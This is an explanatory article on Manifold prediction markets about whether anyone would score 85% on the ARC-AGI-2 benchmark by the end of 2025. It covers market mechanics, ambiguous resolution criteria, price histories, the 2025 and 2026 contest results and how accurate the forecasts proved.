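# Manifold markets on an 85% ARC-AGI-2 score by the end of 2025

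## What ARC-AGI-2 measures and how Manifold prices a question

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that tests whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, released it in March 2025. The Foundation offered $700,000 for an open-source program that could solve 85% of the hidden puzzles on a small computing budget. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, users opened markets on whether anyone would do this before the end of 2025. Nobody did, though the best contest entry reached 24% and commercial systems that could not compete for the prize reached about 54%. Traders therefore had to know which kind of score a question was about.

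### The puzzles and the people who solved them

Each task consists of pairs of coloured grids, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues describe in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A solver sees demonstration pairs, typically two to five, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with up to ten colours. No task requires language or knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

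In the public task e3721c99, for example, some coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key. The solver must give each shape the colour of the key rectangle with the same number of holes. Counting the holes is easy, but the AI systems of early 2025 had trouble seeing that the rectangles were a key. In its launch post, ARC Prize (2025) reported that those systems checked such tasks for symmetry and mirroring, and even recognised connecting elements, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

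A solver, human or machine, gets two attempts at each task. ARC Prize allows the second attempt because some tasks are explicitly ambiguous, so solvers have to guess which reading is right, and because the puzzles themselves may contain mistakes.

To find out whether ordinary people could do the tasks, the Foundation ran supervised sessions with 407 participants. It paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and succeeded in 62% of them, usually in a little over two minutes. The Foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a short summary of the technical report.

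ARC Prize published two human scores from this work, 100% for a "human panel" and 60% for the average individual. The panel scored 100% because the Foundation had removed every task that fewer than two people solved. No one person achieved that score, since the average participant tried only about 33 test grids. The 60% is closer to what one might expect from a member of the public, though it may be somewhat low, because participants earned $5 per solved task in a fixed session and so had a reason to skip hard ones. Chollet and colleagues also report averages of 66% and 75% from other ways of pooling the results. The prize threshold of 85% is well above all of these individual averages but below the score of a panel in which one person's success can make up for another's failure.

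### Why the Foundation replaced the first version

Chollet introduced the original benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20%. In early 2024 the best score was still around 34%, even though developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In a 2024 contest, the best prize-eligible score reached 53.5%.

In December 2024, OpenAI let the Foundation test a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% in a cheaper configuration and 87.5% in one that used 172 times as much computing power. The preview had no public price, so nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what it cost to run. Chollet and colleagues estimate $200 per task for the cheaper run and $20,000 for the expensive one, while a person would do a task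 for about $5. ARC Prize has since recalculated its figures with the price of a later model, and now lists $26 and $4,560.

o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 was above 85%, which was also that benchmark's grand-prize threshold. OpenAI did not win the prize because the Foundation required an efficient, open-source solution, and o3-preview was neither. People who traded on ARC-AGI-2 a few months later therefore had a precedent for a closed system passing the threshold without anyone winning the prize.

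The Foundation had other reasons for a new version besides the o3 result, and had been working on one since well before it. Brute force could solve part of ARC-AGI-1. When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries from the 2020 contest, they found that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly by having a computer search through huge numbers of candidate programs. The organisers had also reused the same 100 hidden tasks in every contest and given out roughly 10,000 scores on them, which risked revealing information about the tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation removed the tasks that had been solved by brute force and wrote new ones in which several rules interact, each step depends on the one before, or a rule changes with its context.

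Scores were much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. At the launch on 24 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a language model without a separate reasoning stage, scored 0%. Among the reasoning systems, ARC Prize put o1-pro at about 1% and estimated 4% for the cheaper version of o3-preview. The winning program from the 2024 contest got 3%. The highest figure at launch was ARC Prize's guess that o3 might reach 15% to 20% if someone spent thousands of dollars on each task. In mid-May the best models were still at 3%, and Chollet and colleagues caution that scores under 5% are mostly noise.

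In the spring of 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was more than 80 points below the 85% threshold, with about nine months left to close the gap. But the best score from an OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-1 had risen from 5% to 87.5% during 2024. It was not obvious which fact traders should give more weight.

### Two tracks with the same 85% mark

The Foundation keeps two sets of 120 hidden tasks. It uses the private set to decide the prize contest, and no outside company has seen those tasks. It uses the semi-private set to measure commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible over time, which is why the set is called semi-private.

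| | Prize contest | Open leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding test | Private test | Semi-private test |
| Eligible systems | Open-source solutions only | Commercial models and selected open-source systems |
| Internet access | None | Allowed |
| Computing budget | About $50 per submission | No contest limit; the Foundation's current policy caps a run at $10,000 |
| Reward for 85% | $700,000 grand prize | None |

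The two tests should be equally hard. The Foundation sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives the same margin for AI scores if a system has not overfitted to one of the sets. A large gap between the tracks therefore reflects their different rules on spending, hardware and models much more than any difference in the puzzles.

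The prize contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, from 26 March to 3 November 2025. While it was open, the public ranking showed each team's score on the semi-private test. Teams learned their private scores only after the contest had closed and they had published their code. Traders could follow a good approximation of the result for months before the official result, which was due in December. If no team reached 85%, the Foundation would carry the grand prize over to the next contest.

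Sources give different limits on computing spending per task in the contest. The $50 budget had to cover a single run through 240 tasks, from the private and semi-private tests combined, or about $0.21 per task. That fits the $0.20 per task that ARC Prize (2025) later reported for the winning entry. The text of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* gives a cap of $0.42, which is $50 divided by 120 tasks instead of 240.

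A third figure, $2.50 per task, does not fit either calculation. ARC Prize (2025) lists it on the contest page as the approximate efficiency that a grand-prize solution needed. But 240 tasks at that rate would cost $600, twelve times the value of the computing that Kaggle provided. An entrant would have reached the hardware limit first, because Kaggle allowed only four mid-range Nvidia processors for twelve hours and no calls to commercial models.

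### How a Manifold market works

Manifold users bet in mana (Ṁ), which they cannot exchange for cash. A new account starts with Ṁ1,000. Anyone can open a market.

A user writes a question, sets the resolution criteria and picks a closing date. The user also pays a creation fee in mana (Ṁ), which becomes the initial liquidity that others trade against. Traders then buy Yes or No shares. When the market resolves, each share on the correct side pays Ṁ1 and the rest pay nothing, so a Yes price of Ṁ0.09 corresponds to a probability of 9%.

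Buying Yes raises the price, and buying No lowers it. The site first matches an order with any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a set price. An automated market maker, a formula that raises the price of a share as people buy it, fills the rest. In a market with little liquidity, one large bet can move the price a long way, and the trader pays more per share than the price shown before the bet.

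A question's creator usually resolves it after trading closes. Manifold lets creators use their own judgment, and its moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional cases, so traders are betting on how the creator will read the criteria as well as on the event. This was a risk for ARC-AGI-2 because a loosely worded question about "85%" could refer to the private test or the semi-private one.

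### Buying No at 9%

At one point in 2025, the Manifold market on the grand prize stood at 9%. A trader who thought this too high could buy one No share for Ṁ1 − Ṁ0.09 = Ṁ0.91, ignoring the small price shift the purchase would cause. If nobody claimed the prize by the deadline, the share would pay Ṁ1, for a profit of Ṁ0.09, or about 10% of the stake.

The trader could also lose the whole stake, so the expected profit is smaller. If the true probability of Yes is *q*, the expected profit per share is 0.09 − *q*. A trader who put the chance at 2% would expect to make Ṁ0.07 per share, a return of 7.7%. That return is attractive two weeks before the deadline but less so eight months before it, because the mana is locked up until then. Someone who could earn 10% on other markets over the same period would leave this one alone, even if they believed the price of Yes was more than four times too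 high.

If the traders who might correct a price all want a return of at least *r* over the remaining time, the most they will pay for a No share is (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*). The Yes price then stops falling at

1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*).

With *q* at 2% and *r* at 5%, the market price settles at 6.7%. At the same *r*, the price would be 4.8% even for an event that everyone knows to be impossible.

The essay *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues more generally that prediction market prices tend to be too close to 50%, with the largest distortion near 0% and 100%, because traders pay now and collect later. Users had noticed by June 2025 how hard it was for markets to get close to 100%, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) mentioned that month.

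Trading fees would add to the distortion. A fee of Ṁ0.01 per share would cut the profit on the No trade from Ṁ0.09 to Ṁ0.08. Manifold has charged trading fees before but lists none in its current FAQ.

Manifold's loans reduce this bias but do not remove it, since part of the stake is always tied up. Under the scheme that the essay analyses, users can borrow back 1% of the mana still locked in a bet each day, interest-free, and repay it when the market resolves. After *T* days a user has recovered 1 − 0.99^*T* of the stake, which is 26% after 30 days, 45% after 60 and 84% after 180. The benefit is small over a week because the loans have little time to build up. In the essay's example, for a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day, a fair one-week bet of Ṁ100 has a value of −Ṁ6.8 without loans and −Ṁ6.6 with them. Over 180 days, the loans reduce the average amount locked up by more than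 half, so they should have helped considerably in a market that stayed open for much of 2025.

There is a little direct evidence that traders respond to this. In the comments under Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one user described borrowing every day since around mid-2025. When the free loans became unavailable for a time, shortly before that January 2026 announcement, this user raised their minimum edge for placing a bet from 1.8% to 4%. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the argument that small mispricings persist when traders have less credit.

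The same announcement brought back the free loans and added margin loans, which users can draw on demand at 0.03% a day. These loans came too late for markets that closed at the end of 2025, but they affect later ones. The post *A tool to find your underperforming Manifold positions and free up capital* advises users, before borrowing, to sell positions that would return less than the interest, about 10.9% a year. If a user borrowed Ṁ0.91 to buy a No share, the interest would equal the Ṁ0.09 profit after about 330 days.

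## The markets on claiming the 85% grand prize

Manifold's main market on the prize was *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, in which 78 people traded Ṁ47,000. Its creator, whose account appears under the names AlanTuring and Yaqubali, opened the market before ARC-AGI-2 existed and later rewrote it for the new benchmark.

### What Yes required

Under Manifold's criteria, the market would resolve Yes only if the Foundation announced and awarded "any portion" of the grand prize to one or more teams before 1 January 2026. If OpenAI had reported 95% on ARC-AGI-2 that summer, the market would still have resolved No, because a closed model could not win the money. The phrase "any portion" fits the official rules, under which ARC Prize would have split the grand prize among up to five teams.

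The wording "announces and awards" is less careful. The Foundation planned to publish its results in December, and a payment could easily have come in January. A strict reader could then have argued that the market should resolve No even though a team had won.

The winning entry also had to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, or on a successor that the Foundation had officially designated, during an official contest. The criteria don't specify which hidden test counts for this score, though the background text above them mentions the private one. If a team had scored 86% on Kaggle's public ranking and then 84% on the private test, it would have failed the award requirement anyway, because the Foundation would have paid nothing.

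Under the last clause, if the Foundation published a new test or changed the threshold, the market would resolve based on the first "public, binding commitment to pay out" the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize, or on the payout itself. The Foundation kept the 85% threshold throughout the 2025 contest, so nobody had to interpret the clause. The creator reused it in a market on the following year, where it caused more trouble.

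The text also wrongly gives the grand prize as $1 million, when the 2025 award was $700,000. The figure probably came from the creator's earlier description, which called the whole contest a "$1,000,000+" competition. Taken literally, the text made a Yes resolution impossible, but none of the traders' surviving comments mention this.

### A question older than its benchmark

One trader asked whether it was a mistake that the market would stop trading on 31 December 2024, a year before its deadline. The creator replied that it was deliberate, because it seemed better for people to predict a year ahead. The market must have existed by the end of 2024, more than two months before the Foundation released ARC-AGI-2. It cannot be much older than that, since the first ARC Prize contest opened in June 2024. People were still trading in 2025, so the creator must have moved the closing date.

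The original description of this market does not survive, but that of a companion market, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, does. An early copy has one paragraph about the contest and its goal of 85% on "the ARC-AGI benchmark", with no mention of a second version or resolution criteria. Later copies have the same text as the January 2026 market, including the new benchmark, the compute cap and the three conditions.

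The creator changed a third market more heavily. *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* had answers labelled 2025, 2027, 2030 and 2050, each meaning "before this year". It later became *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, with date ranges such as 2025–2026 as answers and a description of ARC-AGI-2.

A rewrite like this applies to old bets as well as new ones. A Yes share bought in 2024 and one bought a year later both pay out under whatever reading the creator finally adopts. Anyone who had bought Yes expecting rapid progress on the first version now owned a bet on a much harder test, which unexpectedly benefited anyone who had bought No.

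How unfair the edit was depends on what traders thought they were betting on. The title referred to the grand prize, and in 2025 the only grand prize was for ARC-AGI-2. On that reading, the Foundation changed the odds and the creator only updated the description. But a trader who had relied on the description could reasonably have expected a score on the first benchmark to count. One commenter objected that only a score on ARC-AGI-2 would now win the money, though the complaint was more about the Foundation's decision than the creator's edit.

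It would have been better to leave the old market unchanged and open a new one with the new criteria. Traders could then have chosen which question to bet on.

### Reconstructing the price

The saved copies of Manifold's pages do not include the price chart for the January 2026 market. Each shows one undated price. That price can be no later than the date the page was saved, but it may be earlier, because the site may have served an old version. The number of traders and the amount traded are a better guide to the order of the copies. Neither can fall, so a copy with larger totals shows a later version of the page.

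Each Manifold page also lists related markets with their prices at the time, so readers can compare several markets at roughly the same moment. One of these markets, by the user JacobPfau, is about the first version of the benchmark.

| Page and amount traded on it | Prize before January 2026 | JacobPfau's market | Prize before January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 market, Ṁ8,530 | 22% | 32% | 45% |
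| "Before what year", Ṁ1,585 | 12% | 29% | 45% |
| "Before what year", Ṁ1,665 | 5% | 7% | 35% |
| "Before what year", Ṁ1,665 | 2% | 5% | 35% |
| January 2026 market, Ṁ47,000 (Manifold, Manifold) | 9% and 8% | not shown | not shown |

The 22% and 12% prices come from copies saved before ARC-AGI-2 launched on 24 March 2025. Traders were already doubtful by then, perhaps because they knew a harder test was coming. The amount traded on the page had grown by the time of the 5% and 2% prices, so they are later than the 12% price. They probably date from the middle of 2025, but which of the two came first is unknown.

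It is harder to tell when the price was 8% and 9%. Those prices appear beside the rewritten text, whereas the "Before what year" market still had its old text when the January 2026 market was at 2% and 5%. If the creator rewrote the markets together, the price went from 22% to 12%, fell to 5% or lower, and then recovered to 8% or 9%. A recovery of a few points would need little explanation in a market of this size. The creator may also have updated the January 2026 market first, in which case the 8% and 9% prices could have come before the 5%.

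If the first order of events is right, most of the fall came before the description changed. In that case, traders had already worked out for themselves that the prize now meant ARC-AGI-2, and the new description confirmed it.

ARC Prize confirmed in its results post that the grand prize remained unclaimed and that the winning entry scored 24%. The market should therefore have resolved No under its criteria. The saved copies all show the market still open, so they do not record how its creator resolved it.

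### The same 85% on the first benchmark

JacobPfau's question, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, was almost identical, but its threshold would stay the same even if the Foundation changed its requirements for the prize. It required a score of at least 85% on the private set of Chollet's benchmark. The market was much larger than AlanTuring's, with 202 traders and Ṁ370,000 traded when it stood at 49% in December 2024.

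Traders had some reasons for optimism at the time. One posted the abstract of a November 2024 paper on test-time training, a method in which a model adjusts its own parameters while it works on a puzzle. The method scored 53% on the benchmark's public validation tasks. Combined with other programs, it scored 61.9%, about the average human score. Other traders had less evidence. Someone placed a standing order for Ṁ50,000 of Yes at 75% when the best score was about 30%. When another user pressed a trader to justify such an offer, the trader replied that it was mostly "vibes based". The tasks seemed easy, the trader said, and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

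The words "v1, 2024 dataset" were later added to the market's title. Its price fell to around 30% before ARC-AGI-2 launched and was between 5% and 12% in most later copies. Manifold still showed 12%, probably in October 2025.

The fall came mostly from a change in the contest, since AI systems kept getting better at the puzzles. JacobPfau had protected the question against a change in the threshold, but not against the Foundation switching the contest to ARC-AGI-2, which it did in March 2025. After that, a team with an open-source program that could score 85% on the first version could not enter it to claim the prize. The remaining chance of Yes depended mostly on the Foundation agreeing to run such a program on the old private set, and on JacobPfau counting the result as a claim.

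JacobPfau's market was priced above the January 2026 one in every copy that shows both. The widest gap was 17 points, in the copy that shows 29% and 12%. By the time the prices had fallen to 7% and 5%, it made little difference which version of the benchmark a question named, because traders expected nobody to win a prize on either.

### Allowing commercial models

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had opened a version of JacobPfau's market that allowed closed models. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* refers to ARC-AGI-Pub, the Foundation's secondary leaderboard for the first benchmark. Entrants there could use the internet and far more computing power than in the prize contest, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The best verified result just before the o3 announcement was Jeremy Berman's 53.6%.

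Under Greenblatt's criteria, the date that counted was when someone first reported a method, even if the official submission came much later. Greenblatt would exclude systems whose results on the semi-private tasks suggested heavy overfitting to the public evaluation tasks, because anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. Running costs had to stay roughly within $10,000, though Greenblatt admitted that it was unclear how to apply this limit to a private model without a price.

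That difficulty arose in December 2024 with o3-preview, which passed 85% at a cost far above the limit. Even at the Foundation's later, lower estimate of $4,560 per task, running the expensive configuration on three tasks would have exceeded the $10,000 limit. The cheaper configuration scored 83% on the public tasks, just short of 85%. Greenblatt's market resolved No for the end of 2024, and one trader admitted losing mana by buying before reading the detailed rules.

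Greenblatt's market stood at 91% for the end of 2025. JacobPfau's market fell below 10%, though it had the same threshold, generation of puzzles and deadline. The two differed in the set of tasks, the spending limit and, most importantly, whether commercial models counted. Reading either probability as "the chance that AI reaches 85% on ARC" would have been badly misleading.

Manifold does not appear to have had an ARC-AGI-2 equivalent of Greenblatt's market that would have counted any system reaching 85% by the end of 2025. In July 2025, one forecaster looked for a market on the best commercial score and could not find one. The forecaster had just bet on a contest market after seeing the score of Grok 4, a commercial model from xAI, but read the rules and sold after noticing that the price had not moved in response to Grok 4. A market open to any system would also have resolved No, because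 the best verified score that year was about 54%.

### The market for January 2027

The January 2027 market had the same conditions as its predecessor, but its deadline was a year later. Copies that still list the 2025 markets as open show it at 45%, 35% and, in Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, 30%. The market's own page showed 55% with 70 traders (Manifold), 46% with 75 (Manifold) and 45% with 83 (Manifold) at different times.

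Another market asked whether someone would claim the prize "by end of 2026", which sounds like the same question as the January 2027 market. In the earliest copy, it stood at 63% while the January 2027 market was at 45%. A trader could have bought No in the first for Ṁ0.37 and Yes in the second for Ṁ0.45. If both resolved the same way, the pair would pay Ṁ1 for Ṁ0.82, a return of 22%. But the trader would lose the full Ṁ0.82 if the first resolved Yes and the second No, which could happen if their creators interpreted "the prize" differently. The gap between the markets later narrowed to two points.

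In spring 2026, with about eight months left, a trading bot put the chance of Yes at 12% and bet on No. It explained that the best program within the contest's compute limit had scored 24%, 61 points short, and that even the best commercial model was at about 77%. It also took the Foundation's announcement of ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor, as a sign that the Foundation expected nobody to win the prize on ARC-AGI-2.

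The bot's comment leaves out a change in the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that 2026 was the benchmark's last year on Kaggle, so the grand prize would go to the top score, whatever it was. The rules guaranteed $500,000 for the five best entries, including $425,000 for the winner, and added a $200,000 bonus for reaching 85%.

If the best entry had scored 60%, the Foundation would have awarded its grand prize before January 2027, meeting the market's main condition. The winner would have missed the 85% required by the next line of the criteria. But under the clause on changes, traders should follow the payout if the Foundation alters the threshold, which it had done. That clause would therefore have favoured Yes, despite the 85% requirement.

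The market could arguably have been resolved in March, as soon as the Foundation promised to pay the top scorer. A "public, binding commitment" counts under the criteria, and the prize page described the money as guaranteed. But ARC Prize kept sole discretion over its awards, and first place depended on an interview and on open-sourcing the solution. The price was 45%, so traders evidently did not consider the matter settled.

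The ambiguity could account for much of the distance between the market and the bot. If *p* is the chance that some team reaches 85%, and *w* is the chance that the creator accepts any grand-prize payout, then the probability of Yes is

*w* + (1 − *w*)*p*.

If *p* was 12%, as the bot estimated, *w* must be 37.5% to produce the market's 45%. A trader could therefore have agreed with the bot about the technology and still considered 45% a fair price. Traders may instead have ignored the rule change and been more optimistic than the bot about the contest, and it isn't possible to tell from the price alone which explanation is right.

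The argument became unnecessary when the Foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on the private test (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and all the winning programs are open source and run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Faisal reports that the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus pool, less than the $200,000 in the March rules, but the difference does not affect the market.

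The January 2027 market should resolve Yes under either reading, although the latest saved copy predates the result. If the market does, anyone who bought Yes at 45% that spring would more than double the mana they bet, and the bot would lose its stake.

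## The markets on the winning contest score

Traders' expectations for the winning score are clearer from two Manifold markets by the user Bayesian than from the grand-prize markets, which covered only the 85% threshold. One was about whether the winning contest entry would reach 50%, and the other split the possible scores into ten ranges.

Both markets depended on the score of the entry that won the contest's Top Score Prize in 2025. The prize went to the best eligible entry, however low its score, so it was almost certain to have a winner. Bayesian's text lists the prize as $75,000, but first place eventually paid $25,000. None of the surviving comments mention the difference.

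### Would the winner reach 50%?

Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?* was the busier of the two markets, with 78 traders and Ṁ62,000 traded by the end. One trader placed a standing order for Ṁ5,000 of No at 50%, so anyone pushing the price above 50% would first have had to spend Ṁ5,000 on Yes.

Several traders tried the public puzzles themselves. One reported solving over 90% of them within five minutes and two attempts each, but expected most of them to be much harder for AI. Traders could therefore learn little about the contest from their own results.

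The Manifold market was at 30% in the spring, when only 11 people had traded on the companion market with ten ranges. The price was 20% in a copy saved on 24 May and between 16% and 21% in copies from June, July and September. It had dropped to 6% in a copy saved on 30 October, four days before the contest closed.

At 6%, a No share cost Ṁ0.94 and would pay Ṁ1 about five weeks later, a return of 6.4%. No team ever scored above 27.64% on the contest's public ranking, so a Yes would have needed a jump of more than 22 points in those four days. Even 6% looks too high for such a jump, unless the price was some weeks old when the page was saved. Manifold resolved the market No on 5 December 2025, the day the Foundation announced the winners.

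### Ten ranges for the same score

The second market had only 29 traders and Ṁ12,000 in trading volume at the time of the prices below. A copy of the page saved on 13 September shows the same trader count and volume, so the prices probably date from late summer. The last column is a running total of the prices, starting from the top row.

| Winning score | Price | Price of this range or higher |
|---|---|---|
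| 90–100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 80–90% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 70–80% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 60–70% | 7% | 16.5% |
| 50–60% | 9% | 25.5% |
| 40–50% | 14% | 39.5% |
| 30–40% | 33% | 72.5% |
| 20–30% | 23% | 95.5% |
| 10–20% | 4% | 99.5% |
| 0–10% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Manifold also displayed an expected score of 41.5%. Weighting the midpoint of each range by its price and correcting for rounding gives the same figure. The expected score was higher than the most popular range because traders put a quarter of the probability on scores of 50% or more.

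The 85% threshold falls inside the 80–90% range, so the market implied a chance of reaching it between 1.6%, if all the probability in that range lay below 85%, and 3.5%, if it all lay above. The grand-prize market should have been priced lower, since no team could win the grand prize without scoring at least 85%, but it stood at 8% or 9% in some copies.

This conflict may not be real, because the copies come from different pages and their prices may be months apart. At other times the grand-prize market stood at 5% or 2%, close to what the ranges implied. If the prices do date from the same time, the delay before payout could explain much of the difference, since it tends to keep the prices of long shots too high. The effect should be weaker in the range market, where the site keeps the sum of the ten prices at about 100%, so buying the likely ranges also lowers the prices of the unlikely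 ones.

The two Bayesian markets also gave different chances of a 50% score. The ranges implied a 25.5% chance, while the yes/no market was at 16%. This comparison is more reliable because both prices appear on the same page, although the site may have refreshed them at different times.

A trader could have profited from the gap without predicting the score. One Yes share in the 50% market cost Ṁ0.16, and one share in each of the five ranges below 50% cost Ṁ0.742 together. Exactly one of these six shares would pay Ṁ1 whatever the winning score, since a score of exactly 50% counted as Yes in the first market and as 50–60% in the second. The set cost Ṁ0.902, so the return would have been 10.9% in about three months.

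Such gaps can last because traders earn little mana by closing them. Each purchase narrows the gap, so the profit per set falls to nearly zero and averages about half the initial gap. If the gap had closed after 1,000 sets, the trader would have made roughly Ṁ50 on an outlay of Ṁ950. Someone also had to notice the gap, and only 29 people had traded on the ranges.

### Which scores counted

Some of the probability above 50% may have come from traders who misread the question. "Top Score in 2025" sounds like the best score by any AI system, and commercial models had far more computing power than contest entries. Under the 50% market, a trader called bens wrote that the title and description did not seem to match. Bens noted that the prize required open-source code and about $50 of compute, but the Foundation might report much higher scores for commercial models.

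Bayesian thought the two matched but was not certain, and went to check. After another user linked to the contest rules, Bayesian confirmed that only the prizewinning entry would count, provided the prize worked that way. The clarification suited bens, who had already bet No assuming the more lenient reading.

The title still included "Top Score" in the copy saved on 30 October. It later became *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, which is much clearer but came too late to help most traders. The surviving copies of the range market have no such exchange in their comments. One trader there quoted a leaderboard score of 26.0% but wasn't sure whether the leaderboard's submissions were eligible. If fewer traders in the range market understood the rule, that could also help explain why its prices for 50% or more were higher.

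Misunderstandings continued in the comments on the 50% market. Traders discussed GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI, until one asked what commercial models had to do with the question. Another described losing on a linked market that had risen above 50% before GPT-5's release, when traders expected more from the model than it delivered. The comment doesn't identify that market, so its rules may have been different.

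The forecaster who sold after learning that Grok 4 was ineligible had bought because of a more general argument. The forecaster wrote that when AI scores 30% on a benchmark, people assume that 80% is years away, although the 30% already proves that the method works. Traders could therefore make easy mana, the forecaster argued, by betting on any benchmark where AI had passed 10%, and ARC-AGI-2 was the obvious example. Commercial systems did improve quickly in 2025, to about 54%. But the argument depends on developers being able to do more of what worked, and the contest's compute limit prevented that.

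Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had similar trouble. The site's question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) offered six AI developers and "Another organization" as answers. The 23 participants' final forecast gave 29% to OpenAI, 28% to "Another organization", which was correct, and 17% to Google. OpenAI's best models could not enter the contest. Part of the error came from the question, which directed people to the Foundation's general leaderboard and used cost per task to break ties.

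### How NVARC won with 24%

The contest attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to ARC Prize. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, came first with 24.03% on the private test. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024, came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. The fourth-place entry scored 6.67%.

NVARC was the only prizewinner to score above 20%. If the Foundation had disqualified it and moved everyone else up a place, the winning score would have fallen in the 10–20% range, which traders had given a 4% chance.

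The contest's hardware was too slow for a model that reasons at length about every puzzle, so NVARC did the slow work in advance, as NVIDIA explains. The team used larger open models to combine ideas from existing puzzles into new ones. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 103,000 valid puzzles from this process, and NVARC expanded its training data to 3.2 million examples by adding altered versions. It then trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3 4B, to write the answer grid directly.

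During the contest run, the program used test-time training to adapt this model to each hidden puzzle, as the ARChitects had done in 2024. The ARChitects' design also generates many candidate answers and ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each one when the puzzle is rotated or mirrored. NVARC added a second component based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its answer.

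NVARC scored 27.64% on the public ranking, which used the semi-private test. Bayesian didn't specify in the criteria whether the public or private score counts, but both are below 50% and in the 20–30% range. The range market should have paid out on 20–30%, but the surviving copies all predate the result, so they don't show the payout.

Other teams also scored lower on the private test. The ARChitects fell from 21.67% to 16.53%, and MindsAI from 15.42% to 12.64%. With 120 tasks, chance alone would move the score of a system that solves a quarter of such puzzles by about four points, so no single drop means much. One would expect a consistent fall if teams submit many versions and choose the one with the best public score, since luck has usually raised that score. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) found that repeated runs of an identical NVARC setup varied with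 a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

Giotto.ai, a Swiss company, led for part of the autumn. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's public score rose from 3.75% to 27.08%. The team noticed that its program had been attempting only half of the hidden tasks, and running it on all of them raised the score from 7.08% to 12.08%. A change in training then added almost eight points. Forecasters had good reason to allow for sudden jumps, but getting from 27% to 50% would have taken about three more jumps of that size. Giotto.ai is not among the five prizewinners, and ARC Prize gives no reason in its results post.

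The hardware was capable of a 50% score. In November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh reported 56.67% on the semi-private test with a newer open reasoning model, using the same four processors and the same twelve-hour limit. They had to remove part of the model to make it run efficiently in the available memory. People who bet Yes on Bayesian's question were right that a small budget could produce such a score, but they expected it about a year too early.

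### How accurate the forecasts were

The Brier score, a common way to grade a probability, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Bayesian's 50% market resolved No, so its spring price of 30% has a Brier score of 0.30² = 0.09. The 16% price scores 0.026 and the 6% price 0.004. The scores improved partly because traders learned more about the likely result as the deadline approached. A single outcome cannot show whether 16% was a sensible price, since a guess of 1% made without looking at any evidence would have scored better than all three prices.

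The range market did worse. Traders put 23% on the correct range, which gives a Brier score of 0.77² = 0.593 for that range alone. Adding the squared errors for the other nine ranges brings the score to 0.74, while a trader who knew nothing and put 10% on each range would have scored 0.90. The Brier score gives no credit for near misses, so the 33% that traders put on the neighbouring 30–40% range counts the same as if they had put it on 90–100%. Even so, the market's expected score of 41.5% was more than 17 points too high.

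In *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), on the forecasting site Metaculus, 124 people predicted what the top public score would be on 31 August, two months before the contest closed. When predictions ended on 1 August, the median was 23.95%, with half of the probability between 21.96% and 26.68% and 8.7% above 30%.

This forecast was bolder than it now seems. The ARChitects briefly led the public ranking on 21 July, and their score was still only 16.94% on 11 August, so the median implied a rise of at least seven points in under six weeks. Metaculus resolved the question on 1 September. In September, Vinn and Hu (2025) reported in *Swiss AI startup Giotto.ai seeks funding at over $1 billion valuation* that Giotto.ai was leading with 25%. If the company had reached that score by the end of August, the median was about one point too low.

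Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) resolved to the range from 20% to 30%. Its 17 forecasters gave that range a final probability of 54%, for a Brier score of 0.46² = 0.212, compared with 0.593 for the same range on Manifold. They put 28% on scores from 30% to 45% and 1% on 85% or more.

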